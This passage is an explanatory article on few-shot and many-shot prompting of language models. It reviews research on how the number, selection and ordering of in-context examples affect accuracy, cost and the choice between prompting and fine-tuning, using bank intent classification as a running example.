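# How many examples to put in a few-shot prompt, and why studies disagree about long example sets

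## What few-shot prompting is and why the number of examples became a choice

Few-shot prompting gets a language model to do a task by showing it solved examples in the prompt. A language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. If the prompt contains a few inputs with their correct outputs, followed by a new input without one, the likeliest continuation is the missing output. The model doesn't need to be retrained, but the person writing the prompt has to decide how many examples to include, and studies disagree about that choice.

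Suppose a bank wants to sort customers' messages by intent, meaning what the customer wants, so that each message reaches the right team. The prompt could look like this:

```
query: I paid by card on Monday and the payment still hasn't cleared.
intent: pending card payment

query: Every shop terminal rejects my card.
intent: card not working

query: My new card came in the post. How do I switch it on?
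intent: activate my card

query: There's a direct debit on my statement that I never agreed to.
intent:
```

The messages are made up, but the labels and general layout come from Banking-77 as Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues formatted it for their experiments in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024). Banking-77 is a public collection of bank customers' messages sorted into 77 intents.

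Each solved pair of query and intent is a *demonstration*, or example, which consists of one input and the desired output. A *shot* is one demonstration, so this is a 3-shot prompt. A *zero-shot* prompt has only an instruction and no demonstrations, a *few-shot* prompt has from one to a few dozen, and a *many-shot* prompt has roughly a hundred or more, though the boundary between few and many isn't fixed. The *label space* is the set of answers the task allows, here the 77 intents. *In-context learning* is a model's use of demonstrations in its prompt to do a task, with no change to the model itself.

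Much of this vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper contrasts few-shot prompting with *fine-tuning*, then the usual method, in which a model is trained further on a labelled dataset, typically of thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds.

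The last message in the bank prompt disputes a direct debit, and none of the prompt's three labels fits it. The right label is among the 74 that the prompt never mentions, so a model may well answer with something sensible that is not on the bank's list. The bank could fix this by listing all 77 labels in an instruction, or by adding examples until every label has appeared at least once. A large number of labels is therefore one reason to use more examples.

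### How a model uses its demonstrations

A model first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words. It then passes them through a stack of layers, which update a list of numbers for each token. Components called attention heads do much of the updating. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens up to that point, giving more weight to the ones it scores as relevant. At the final "intent:" in the bank prompt, the heads can draw on every earlier message and label.

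Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, describe one well-known type, the induction head. It attends to whatever came right after earlier occurrences of the current token and copies that information forward. In the bank prompt, an induction head at the last "intent:" would copy forward the labels that followed the earlier ones, "pending card payment", "card not working" and "activate my card", as candidate answers.

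The demonstrations don't change the model's weights. They affect only the temporary numbers the model computes while reading that prompt. They have no influence on a request that omits them, so even a long set has to be included every time.

Larger models, at least, probably don't rely mainly on copying labels forward. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled selected heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten demonstrations in each prompt. Accuracy fell sharply when they disabled "function-vector" heads, whose output compactly encodes the task. If researchers extract this encoding and add it to the model's computation, the model can do the task without demonstrations. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads, which do this copying, while sparing the top function-vector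 heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling heads at random.

Yang and colleagues give induction heads a bigger role than Yin and Steinhardt do, as part of the mechanism that identifies the label space. It isn't clear who is right about how much these heads matter. Yang and colleagues used eight demonstrations per prompt, and Yin and Steinhardt used ten, so how far either account applies to a prompt with a thousand is an open question.

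### Recognising a task and learning one

Demonstrations can help in two ways. They can tell the model which of the tasks it learned in training it is facing, or teach it a new rule. Brown and colleagues noted this ambiguity in a footnote in 2020 and said their terms were meant to cover both.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two and gave them names. *Task recognition* means identifying the task from the kinds of inputs and the kinds of labels on show, then applying what the model already knows. *Task learning* means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. Their definition of pure recognition is that the pairing carries no information:

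p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Here x is the new input, y is a possible answer, and the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the demonstrations. The left side is the probability of the answer given the demonstrations as pairs. The right side is its probability given the inputs and the labels as two separate lists. If the two are equal, shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would not change the model's predictions.

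This suggests an experiment, and Pan and colleagues ran it on 16 classification datasets with three families of models (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT). They compared three kinds of prompt:

- Prompts with correct labels, where the model can use both abilities.
- Prompts with labels drawn at random from the label space. The pairing is now useless, so any success comes from recognition.
- Prompts where arbitrary symbols such as numbers replace the labels, with no instruction. The model has no prior reason to connect a movie review with "1", so success requires learning the mapping.

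With random labels, even very small models scored well above chance. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. But accuracy stayed roughly flat with more demonstrations (up to 32) and with larger models. When the labels were symbols, extra demonstrations gave small models almost no improvement, while larger models kept improving. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to do as well with symbols as with ordinary correct labels. Improvement was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

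These models are old, 32 demonstrations is not many by current standards, and the tests covered only classification. But the distinction has held up reasonably well on newer models. In models from the Llama 3, Qwen and Yi families, Yang and colleagues found that largely different attention heads do the two jobs. Some push the model's internal state towards the set of candidate labels, while others push it towards the correct label and away from the others. Pan and colleagues question their own distinction, since learning a mapping to arbitrary symbols might turn out to be an elaborate kind of recognition. For someone writing a prompt, that doubt matters less than the practical pattern, which is that adding demonstrations soon stops helping if they only identify the task, but can help for longer if they carry a rule the model lacks.

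How much the demonstrations need to teach depends on the bank's labels. If the labels are plain phrases like "activate my card", a few demonstrations will show the format, and the model can mostly rely on its general knowledge of banking for the rest. If the bank files the same messages under internal codes such as "Q7" and "R2", the model may have no way to learn what the codes mean except from the demonstrations. Banking-77 is somewhere between these cases. A model knows what a pending payment is, but the exact boundaries between similar payment problems are the bank's own convention, and 77 intents require many such boundaries.

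### From a limit to a choice

A model's *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, and for several years it determined how many demonstrations researchers used. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, and Brown and colleagues allowed as many demonstrations as would fit, usually between 10 and 100.

Windows then grew quickly. Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* lists 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 in 2022, and 8,192, then 32,768, then 128,000 for GPT-4 in 2023. Claude Sonnet 4 reached a million tokens in 2025, when, as Willison noted in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, Google and OpenAI already had models of that size. By early 2026 a million was common enough that AI Central's *The million token models* no longer treated window size as a difference between leading models, and argued that how well a model uses its window now matters more. According to Anthropic's *Models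 overview*, all four of the company's latest models take a million tokens, including Haiku 5.5, the small model it recommends for high-volume jobs like classification. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the prompt can fill 922,000.

The number of demonstrations that fit in a window of that size depends on their length. Bertsch and colleagues report an average of 27.4 tokens for a Banking-77 demonstration, counting the message, the label and the formatting. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that a geometry problem with its reasoning written out can be about 30 times longer than that. This makes it roughly 820 tokens. Researchers call a demonstration that includes the reasoning steps as well as the answer a *chain-of-thought demonstration*. The table adds a middle case, SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with short summaries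 that Bertsch and colleagues also used. The last three columns are calculated by simple multiplication and division, and they ignore the space that the instruction and the new input take up.

| Demonstration | Tokens each | Tokens for 1,000 | How many fit in 2,048 tokens | How many fit in 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank message with its intent (Banking-77) | 27.4 | 27,400 | 74 | about 36,000 |
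| Chat conversation with a summary (SAMSum) | 167.9 | 167,900 | 12 | about 6,000 |
| Geometry problem with written reasoning | about 820 | about 820,000 | 2 | about 1,200 |

By this arithmetic, GPT-3's context window could not have held even one demonstration of each of the 77 intents. A current model could fit all 10,003 examples in the Banking-77 training set, about 274,000 tokens, and have most of its window left. Window size can still limit the number of geometry demonstrations with reasoning, since a thousand of them would take up most of a million-token window.

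The average lengths somewhat overstate how many demonstrations will fit in a prompt. At 27.4 tokens each, 149 Banking-77 demonstrations should fit in the 4,096-token window of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, but Bertsch and colleagues report a maximum of 100. They report 838 for a version with a 32,000-token window. Both maximums imply roughly 40 tokens per demonstration. Models also differ in how they split text into tokens, so it is safer to plan a long prompt by counting the tokens in the actual text with the tokenizer of the model being used.

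Longer prompts also cost more. At OpenAI's listed price for GPT-6 Astra of $10 per million input tokens, a thousand bank demonstrations add about 27 cents to every request, or about 3 cents once OpenAI's servers have cached them for reuse. OpenAI also doubles the input price for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, which the full Banking-77 training set would just exceed. In March 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced one per-token price across the whole window. For a short classification task, then, choosing the number of demonstrations is now mostly a matter of weighing the gain in accuracy against the cost.

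### Five in total or five per class

Studies count shots differently. In most of the literature, a 5-shot prompt contains five demonstrations in total, but some classification studies mean five for each class, or label. Counted per class, a 5-shot prompt contains 10 demonstrations for a task with two classes and 385 for Banking-77, which has 77.

In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) count shots per class and give the total number of demonstrations as N = n × C, where n is the number of shots per class and C is the number of classes. On Banking-77, one shot per class is 77 demonstrations, 50 per class is 3,850 and 70 per class is 5,390. They report that the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model levelled off at around 50 to 70 shots per class. Someone who mistook this for the total would use too few demonstrations to cover all 77 intents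 even once.

Bertsch and colleagues count the total, so their 1,000-shot prompts on the same dataset contain about 13 demonstrations per class on average. The number per class varies because they drew the demonstrations at random. Even if all 77 intents were equally common, 77 random draws would leave about 28 of them with no demonstration, whereas one shot per class covers them all. So two prompts with the same total can give the model quite different information about the label space. From here on, "20-shot" means 20 demonstrations in total unless the text says "per class".

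Advice on how to use this room falls into roughly three groups. The first is to use many examples, because Bertsch and colleagues, among others, found that accuracy was still rising with thousands of examples on tasks with many possible labels. The second is to use few, because some studies find that accuracy peaks between 5 and 25 examples and then falls, and developers also tend to recommend short sets. The third is that anyone with a thousand labelled examples should fine-tune a model on them, paying for the training once instead of sending the whole set with every request.

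## The case for using hundreds or thousands of examples

People who favour long example sets start from the machine-learning rule of thumb that a system should do better if it can use more labelled examples, because they carry information about the task. On this view, prompts held a handful of examples only because context windows were small, and that limit has gone. If all of a bank's labelled messages fit in a prompt, the bank has no obvious reason to pick only 20. Open models have room for this too. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) lists million-token windows for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 3.6 and for DeepSeek-V4.

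Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, argue that the difficulty has shifted from selecting the best few examples to collecting enough of them. Bertsch and colleagues (2024) propose putting as much of a dataset as possible in the prompt, having the model process it once, and reusing the stored result for every query. They see this as an alternative to both fine-tuning and picking a subset for each query. Their experiments are the usual reference for the idea on open models, although the models are now old. A 2024 Google DeepMind paper popularized the term "many-shot". According to *AdapShot* (2026), that paper found substantial gains from hundreds of demonstrations.

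### From 10 examples to 1,000

Bertsch and colleagues used five classification datasets and one summarisation dataset. Most of their results come from five models of about 7 billion parameters: three versions of Llama-2, with context windows of 4,096, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens, plus Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each dataset, they shuffled the training examples ten times, used the first n from each shuffle as the prompt, and averaged the results so that no single draw decided the outcome. They scored every prompt on the same 250 test items. On the classification tasks, they also restricted the output to valid labels.

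Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of the 80,000-token Llama-2 by an average of 36.8 points across the five classification datasets, with a largest gain of 50.8 points. The table gives that model's results. "Retrieved" means a search tool chose different examples for each query. The SAMSum scores are BERTScores rather than accuracies, and measure how close a summary is in meaning to one a person wrote.

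| Dataset | What the model does | Labels | Best score, random examples | Best score, retrieved examples | Random examples needed for 95% of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Sorts questions by broad type of answer | 6 | 90.0 | 94.3 | 75 |
| TREC-fine | Sorts the same questions by detailed type | 50 | 77.2 | 83.9 | 500 |
| NLU | Sorts requests to a digital assistant | 68 | 87.5 | 89.6 | 500 |
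| Banking-77 | Sorts bank customers' messages | 77 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 750 |
| Clinic-150 | Sorts requests from ten subject areas | 151 | 89.3 | 93.8 | 1,000 |
| SAMSum | Summarises chat conversations | none | 81.2 | 80.7 | not reported |

The average gain is real, but it is measured from a weak starting point. Ten random examples can show at most 10 of Banking-77's 77 labels, and the prompts had no instruction listing the others. A thousand examples show practically all of them. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from showing the model what the labels are, which an instruction might have done in a few hundred tokens. On TREC, which has only six labels, 75 examples were enough to come within 5% of the best score.

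The last column also shows that accuracy rises slowly towards the end. On Banking-77, the model reached about 84% accuracy with 750 examples, or 95% of its best accuracy. Another thousand examples added roughly four points. Still, 750 examples are far beyond the few-shot range and take up only about 2% of a million-token window.

The number of labels explains part of the difference between datasets. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by deleting a random half of the labels and remeasuring the 95% point, averaging over three deletions. With the same Llama-2 model, the point fell from 43% of the window to 29% on Banking-77 and from 50% to 23% on Clinic-150, but it rose from 25% to 32% on TREC-fine. Something besides the label count must therefore matter, but they don't identify it.

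Gains on summarisation were much smaller. SAMSum scores kept improving up to at least 250 examples, but the five models' best scores were all between 79.8 and 82.0.

Bertsch and colleagues found no case where a longer set did significantly worse than a shorter one, but they left out tasks where that might have happened. Li and colleagues' benchmark LongICLBench includes tasks on which long prompts don't reliably help. Bertsch and colleagues looked at two of these, TacRED and Discovery. Accuracy on TacRED already fell between 1 and 10 examples, and on Discovery it was near zero at every length. They treated these as separate failures and restricted their analysis to tasks without them. That is a defensible way to study how many-shot prompting works when it succeeds, but it makes the absence of declines in their results weak evidence of how common declines are.

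Bertsch and colleagues also ran two of the strongest models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on Clinic-150 with 50 to 3,000 examples. Both models improved past the usual few-shot range and then levelled off quite early. Because the researchers could not restrict Claude to valid labels, they let both models answer freely. The number of invalid labels kept falling even after accuracy had stopped rising, so at least some of the benefit came from learning the list of labels. They ran each model only once per prompt length, so the exact shape of the curves is uncertain. They conclude that strong models may get diminishing returns on simple intent classification even at 1,000 examples.

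### Using the same set for every query

Before long context windows, researchers put much of their effort into choosing the right examples. One common method is to retrieve the training examples most similar to each new query. For the disputed direct debit in the bank prompt, a search tool would look for other messages that mention direct debits, and their labels would probably include the correct one.

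Retrieving the example instead of choosing it at random makes a large difference when the prompt has only one. A random example from Banking-77 almost always has the wrong label, while a retrieved one often has the right label. Bertsch and colleagues found that BM25, a standard search method that scores texts by the words they share, beat random choice by 51.5 points at 1 shot but by only 4.9 points at 1,500 shots. In their longest prompts, the lead was never more than 5 points on any classification dataset, and on TREC it was 1.8. The best scores in the table differ by more in places, partly because retrieval often peaked before the longest prompt. BM25 and a search method that compares meanings also performed differently with few examples but became indistinguishable with many.

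Supporters value a fixed random set of examples mainly because it saves computation. If every query needs its own examples, the model has to process a new prompt each time. The model processes a fixed set only once, and a server can then store the result and reuse it. That saving may justify scoring a few points lower.

The same results can also support using fewer, better-matched examples. The original Llama-2, whose window holds about 100 Banking-77 examples, reached 93.2% accuracy when BM25 chose them. The 80,000-token version reached at most 88.1% with random examples. Having thousands of labelled messages was clearly valuable, but most of them did not need to be in the prompt. Someone who can run a search for each query and wants the highest accuracy may do better with a hundred well-matched examples than with 1,750 random ones.

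The order of the examples also mattered less as their number grew. When Bertsch and colleagues reshuffled the examples within a prompt, the share of predictions that changed was less than half as large at 1,000 shots as at 10 on every dataset. On reasoning tasks, however, the effect of order can grow with more examples.

Sorting the examples so that those with the same label were together lowered accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points at 1,169 shots with the 32,000-token Llama-2. Sorting made little difference in short prompts, because few labels appeared more than once. Anyone who copies a spreadsheet sorted by category into a prompt should therefore shuffle the rows first.

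Baek and colleagues tested selection on larger models and more kinds of task. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets, which covered translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. They compared random choice with four methods:

- picking the examples most similar to the query
- picking examples as different from each other as possible
- ordering examples from easy to hard
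- using only hard examples

In 216 comparisons, 54 for each selection method, the chosen examples did significantly better than random ones in only 18. Since the tests used a 5% threshold, chance could account for several of these. The exception was picking very different examples for classification, which helped in 6 of 15 comparisons, too many to explain by chance. Three more recent selection methods did no better overall.

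Baek and colleagues represented each example as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and measured the volume that a set of examples encloses. In almost every dataset, 64 examples enclosed more than 80% of the volume of the full set, whichever method chose them. Clever selection therefore adds little variety, which would explain why it matters so little. Adding more examples can't add much variety either. If accuracy still rises beyond 64 examples, the likelier reason is that the set gets denser, which gives a new query a better chance of having a close match.

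### When there are not enough examples

Many tasks don't have thousands of labelled examples, so Baek and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write more. For each task, the model generated 3,000 synthetic examples, using real ones as a guide, and then scored each for quality. The researchers kept the 1,500 with the highest scores and added them to the real examples.

The reported improvement of about 5% is relative. Gemini Pro's average score across 15 datasets rose from 0.574 to 0.601, or 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. Gains varied widely by task. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 92.7% on a date reasoning task, but only from 87.8% to 88.9% on Banking-77.

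The benefit of adding synthetic examples depended on filtering them for quality and combining them with real ones. When Baek and colleagues skipped the filter, translation scores were no better than with the real examples alone, and the gains in reasoning and classification shrank. When they used only synthetic examples, scores on all three kinds of task fell below those from the real examples. They also gave some of the examples wrong outputs, and performance held up fairly well as long as these made up less than a quarter of the set. Beyond that it dropped, most of all in translation into languages such as Bemba and Ewe, where the model has less prior knowledge to draw on.

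They came nowhere near filling the context window with new examples, though their work is sometimes taken as advice to do so. At peak performance, the synthetic examples took up less than 3% of the window. In a separate test, they approached the limit by repeating examples once a dataset ran out, and performance generally began to fall once the prompt used more than a quarter of the window. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a two-million-token window, that would be about 500,000 tokens. Repeated examples add length without adding information, so this test can't show what half a million tokens of new examples would do. It does show that length can hurt performance, so new examples would have to add enough information to outweigh that effect.

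### Compared with fine-tuning on the same examples

A thousand labelled examples are also enough to fine-tune a model, so Bertsch and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the same datasets. They used full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They kept the version from each training run that scored highest on the test items, which gave fine-tuning a slight advantage.

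Prompting generally beat LoRA when examples were scarce, and on most datasets LoRA never matched the best long prompts, even with more data. Full fine-tuning did catch up, and on most datasets it achieved the highest accuracy when trained on far more examples than the context window could hold. Clinic-150, which has 151 labels, was the exception, since neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting there with the same number of examples. This is probably because a classifier with many labels needs a lot of data to have enough examples of each label.

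Many-shot prompting also outperformed LoRA on a somewhat newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 91% average accuracy with 2,400 to 3,450 examples in the prompt, against 83% for LoRA on the same examples. But LoRA reached 90% when it could use the full training sets.

Fine-tuned models are cheaper to run because they don't have to attend to thousands of examples for each query. Bertsch and colleagues say that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 for anyone who cares mostly about running costs. How much this matters depends on the model and on caching. In Xiao and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a query using about 90,000 tokens of cached examples took roughly a third longer than one to the fine-tuned model, but setting up the fine-tuned model took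 more than 200 times as long as setting up the cache. The cache needed 11.1 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.01 for the fine-tuned model's LoRA matrices. Prompting is most attractive when the examples change often, since replacing a few of them requires no training.

### Looking up examples or learning a rule

A thousand examples could work better than ten in at least two ways. The model might combine all of them into a better rule for telling the labels apart. Or it might find the few examples most like the new message and use their labels, and a larger set is more likely to contain a good match. Bertsch and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they call retrieval in context. This retrieval happens inside the model, through attention, rather than with a search tool.

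They tested it by limiting how much the examples could influence each other:

1. They divided the examples in the prompt into blocks, for instance ten blocks of 50.
2. They let each block attend only to itself, to the two blocks before it and to the first block in the prompt. The first block is there because models tend to direct spare attention to the start of a text, and they work badly if it is out of reach.
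3. They let the new message attend to every example, as usual.
4. They compared the accuracy with that of ordinary, unrestricted attention.

These restrictions should greatly worsen the model's performance if it has to build a rule by relating examples across the whole set, but they should hardly matter if it only has to find good matches, because it can still compare the new message with every example.

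With 500 Banking-77 examples in blocks of 50, the 80,000-token Llama-2 scored 77.5%, against 80.0% with full attention. Bertsch and colleagues also varied the block size and the number of examples separately. With the set of examples fixed, blocks of 50 were enough to recover 95% of the full accuracy on Banking-77, but blocks of fewer than 10 gave accuracy near zero, so the model needs some other examples in the same block to process each one properly. With the block size fixed at about 10 or more, adding blocks raised accuracy greatly, even though each example still had the same number of others in its block. The gain came from giving the new message more examples to attend to, and Bertsch and colleagues infer from this that the model is looking up examples in the prompt.

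It's good evidence that examples needn't attend directly to distant examples. It is weaker evidence against the model inferring a rule from many examples, because the new message can attend to every example at once and the model could still combine them at that point. Information can also travel between blocks in steps. In each layer, a block takes in information from two blocks back, including what those blocks took in from earlier ones. With ten blocks, information could cross the whole set in about five layers, and this model has 32.

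Xiao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original experiment, partly answer the second worry. They found that the same pattern reduced accuracy only slightly at 90,000 tokens, where there are roughly 50 to 70 blocks and passing information along them would take most or all of the layers. On Llama-2 with about 1,000 examples, average accuracy over the five classification datasets was 84% with full attention and 82% with the restricted pattern. Removing the two preceding blocks, so that each block could attend only to itself and the first block, reduced accuracy to 27%. If the model were only looking up examples, it's not obvious why accuracy would fall so far, since each example still has dozens of neighbours. The model might simply perform poorly with an attention pattern it wasn't trained on.

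*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides more direct evidence by tracing a lookup inside three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompts paired sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. Attention matches a query against *keys* and copies the *values* stored with the matching keys. Gao and Gao found that each label in the prompt acts as an entry in a small memory, with the class of the preceding sentence as its key and the label itself as its value. When the model reaches the new sentence, about 90 attention heads compare that sentence's class with the keys and copy the labels that match.

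The researchers made pairs of prompts that differed in one place and moved pieces of the model's internal state from one to the other. Swapping the labels affected the answer mostly through the values, while swapping a sentence for one of the other class affected it mostly through the keys. They also disabled 20 of the attention heads that do the matching, which roughly halved the odds of the correct label over the wrong one. Disabling 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

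Accuracy rose with repetition, from about 20% with one example per class to 60 to 80% with two and 96% with six. The models seem less likely to copy labels until at least one label has appeared twice. Gao and Gao found the same mechanism, including this dependence on repetition, in models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from one family. If much larger models also work this way, a prompt with exactly one example of every label would be a poor choice.

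Unlike the lookup Bertsch and colleagues describe, this one depends on an example's class rather than on how closely its wording or topic resembles the new sentence. Replacing an example with another of the same class barely changed the answer. When the labels depended on something the model doesn't represent in a usable form, such as the third letter of a word, the model never connected it to the labels, however many examples it saw. Most of Gao and Gao's tests had two classes and at most 12 examples, and the formula they fitted to the heads' attention failed at 18 examples. In the longer prompts, extra examples of a class shared a nearly fixed amount of attention instead of attracting more. There is little basis for applying the details to 77 classes and a thousand examples.

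Looking up similar examples can't be the whole explanation. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out that a model which only copies labels from similar examples must fail when the right label isn't in the prompt, yet models sometimes answer correctly then. Some tasks also require the whole set of examples. Xiao and colleagues give the example of estimating what percentage of a set of reviews is positive, where finding the closest match doesn't help. The useful length of a prompt may depend on whether the task requires the whole set or only similar examples. *AdapShot* cites work by Zou and colleagues in which models could handle 64,000 tokens when they needed only similar examples, but some got worse at 16,000 when they had to learn from all of them.

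If the model works by lookup, more examples would help the bank. Its hardest messages fall near the boundary between two similar intents, and each added example near that boundary makes a close match more likely. Lookup would also explain why retrieving a hundred examples with a search tool works so well, since the tool does much of the matching before the model starts.

### Newer models

Recent studies offer some support for longer sets, but few go past 128 examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, tested 0 to 128 random examples and averaged the results over ten draws. Performance on two-way classification levelled off at around 16 to 32 examples. Performance on classification into many categories was still improving at 128 on every model, which fits what Bertsch and colleagues found on tasks with many labels.

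Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave 0 to 32 examples to models that read images as well as text. They used ten fixed sets of examples for each task and number of examples. Some of the images contradict what a model learned in training, such as a peacock with three legs. When asked to count the legs, a model often answers two. The examples in the prompt show other animals with the correct counts, and similar tests cover colour, shape, direction and position.

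Larger models gained more and were still improving between 16 and 32 examples. For the largest, Qwen3-VL 235B, 16 examples raised accuracy by 27.2 points on the images that defy expectation but by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The examples seem to have made the model rely on the image over its assumptions, since teaching the answer format alone should have raised accuracy about equally on both kinds of image.

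The examples helped much less with skills the models lacked. When Wang and colleagues asked models to count 8 to 16 simple shapes, examples gave no reliable improvement, and for some counts accuracy fell below the zero-shot level. On ordinary animal pictures, 16 examples lowered the two largest models' counting accuracy by 6 to 7 points. So the steady gains in this study mostly reflect abilities the models already had. This benefit is different from learning a bank's own boundaries between 77 intents, and there's no particular reason to expect it to keep growing with hundreds of examples.

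Video models show similarly mixed results. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) gave two current models, Seedance 2.5 and Google's Gemini Omni 1.1, up to five examples on most tasks. On many tasks, errors fell with more examples. On some reasoning tasks, such as mazes and rolling balls, errors fell and then rose again, partly because the models blended elements from several examples.

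Researchers have tested the largest example sets in translation. Ademtew and Birbo, in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, report gains from few to many examples in Amharic, for both translation and sentiment classification. Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, tested prompts of up to a million tokens with Javanese and Sundanese, using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Quality rose at first, then mostly stopped improving between 16,000 and 65,000 tokens, a small fraction of the context window. It dropped when the examples filled more than about half of the window, in some settings to near or below the zero-shot level. Both models are small and have unusually long windows, and larger models might hold up better.

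Nobody appears to have published a test with hundreds of examples on the leading language models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is indirect. *EdgeBench* (2026) compares two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long agent tasks, and the one with a million-token window scored 4 to 6 points higher than the one with 200,000 tokens. A current model can evidently use a long window, but in these tasks the window held a record of the model's own work rather than labelled examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's early plateau on Clinic-150 suggests that today's stronger models may need fewer examples for ordinary intents with descriptive names. That advantage would be smaller where the labels follow a private convention, as the bank's payment categories do.

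## The case for stopping at a handful

People who favour short example sets think the first few examples provide most of the benefit. These examples show the model the task and what an answer should look like, and a capable model can supply the rest from its training. Each further example tends to help less but still adds to the cost of every request, and past some point more examples may even lower accuracy. Short sets are also easier to maintain, because a person can read all five examples and correct a bad one, but will probably never reread five hundred.

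This view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that accuracy soon rises too little to justify adding more examples, and the second is that accuracy falls as more are added.

### What the first few examples add

*Meta-Tool* (2026) reports how well small language models learned to use software tools on four benchmarks, with prompts that contained the tools' documentation and zero to five examples. The average score was 35.0% with one example and 47.0% with five, and gains were smaller after the third. A single well-formatted example was enough to get the structure of the output right. On a benchmark for writing commands in bash, a language for controlling a computer by typed instructions, scores stayed between 46% and 54% regardless of the number of examples. The models apparently knew bash already, or didn't know it well enough for examples to help.

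These results are a good argument for using a few examples rather than only one, which would have lowered scores by 12 points on average. They can't show what a sixth or a twentieth example would have done.

In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested a slightly wider range, from 0 to 15 examples, on five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The task was natural language inference, which here meant judging whether one sentence follows from another or answers a question. They used three datasets and averaged the results over ten draws of examples. For three of the models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral), the number of examples made little difference on two of the datasets. The researchers conclude that a few representative examples often do as well as a larger set.

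But the best number varied a lot. Llama 3.1 did best with one example on every dataset, while Gemma 2 did best with 10 or 15. The best number was 10 or 15 in seven of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. In four of those seven it was 15, the most the researchers tried, so accuracy may still have been rising. One-example prompts also had an advantage, because the researchers tested an example of each label separately, which gave these prompts two or three chances to get the top score.

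Very short sets can also fail badly. On the dataset with three labels, Phi-4-mini's predictions collapsed with up to five examples, and with only one example it gave nearly every input the same label. With 10 to 15 examples, it did about as well as Gemma 2, the strongest model in the study. Someone who tested only one, three and five examples would have underestimated Phi-4-mini.

### Sorting software requirements

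The best-known evidence that extra examples do harm comes from Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*. They use *over-prompting* to mean a fall in performance caused by adding examples past the best number. Their task was to classify software requirements. Functional requirements state what a program must do, such as "The system shall email a receipt", while non-functional requirements state how well it must do it, such as rules about speed or security.

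They tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each, they tried eight set sizes from 0 to 160 examples and three ways of choosing the examples:

- random sampling
- semantic embedding, which picks examples closest in meaning to the new requirement
- TF-IDF, which picks examples that share words with the new requirement and gives more weight to rare words

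With every method, they took one example from each class in turn so that common classes didn't crowd out rare ones. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's assignments to a class that are correct with the share of the class's members it finds.

TF-IDF gave the best results for every model except Llama 3.2 3B. With TF-IDF examples, the models behaved in four different ways on PURE, the larger of the two datasets:

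- GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at about 5 to 20 examples and then gradually declined.
- DeepSeek-V3 levelled off.
- Mistral 7B kept improving.
- Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start.

Four of the seven models fit the usual summary of this paper, that performance peaks early and then falls. Tang and colleagues plot the declines but mostly describe their size in words such as "gradually", which could mean a trivial loss or a serious one. The decline is clearer for Llama 3.2 3B. On PROMISE, the smaller dataset, it stopped following the task when given more than 20 examples, and either labeled every requirement functional or guessed.

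A requirement in PURE averages about 15 words, so 160 of them come to roughly 2,400 words plus labels. Every model in the study could accept at least 16,000 tokens, so if the declines are real, a full context window didn't cause them.

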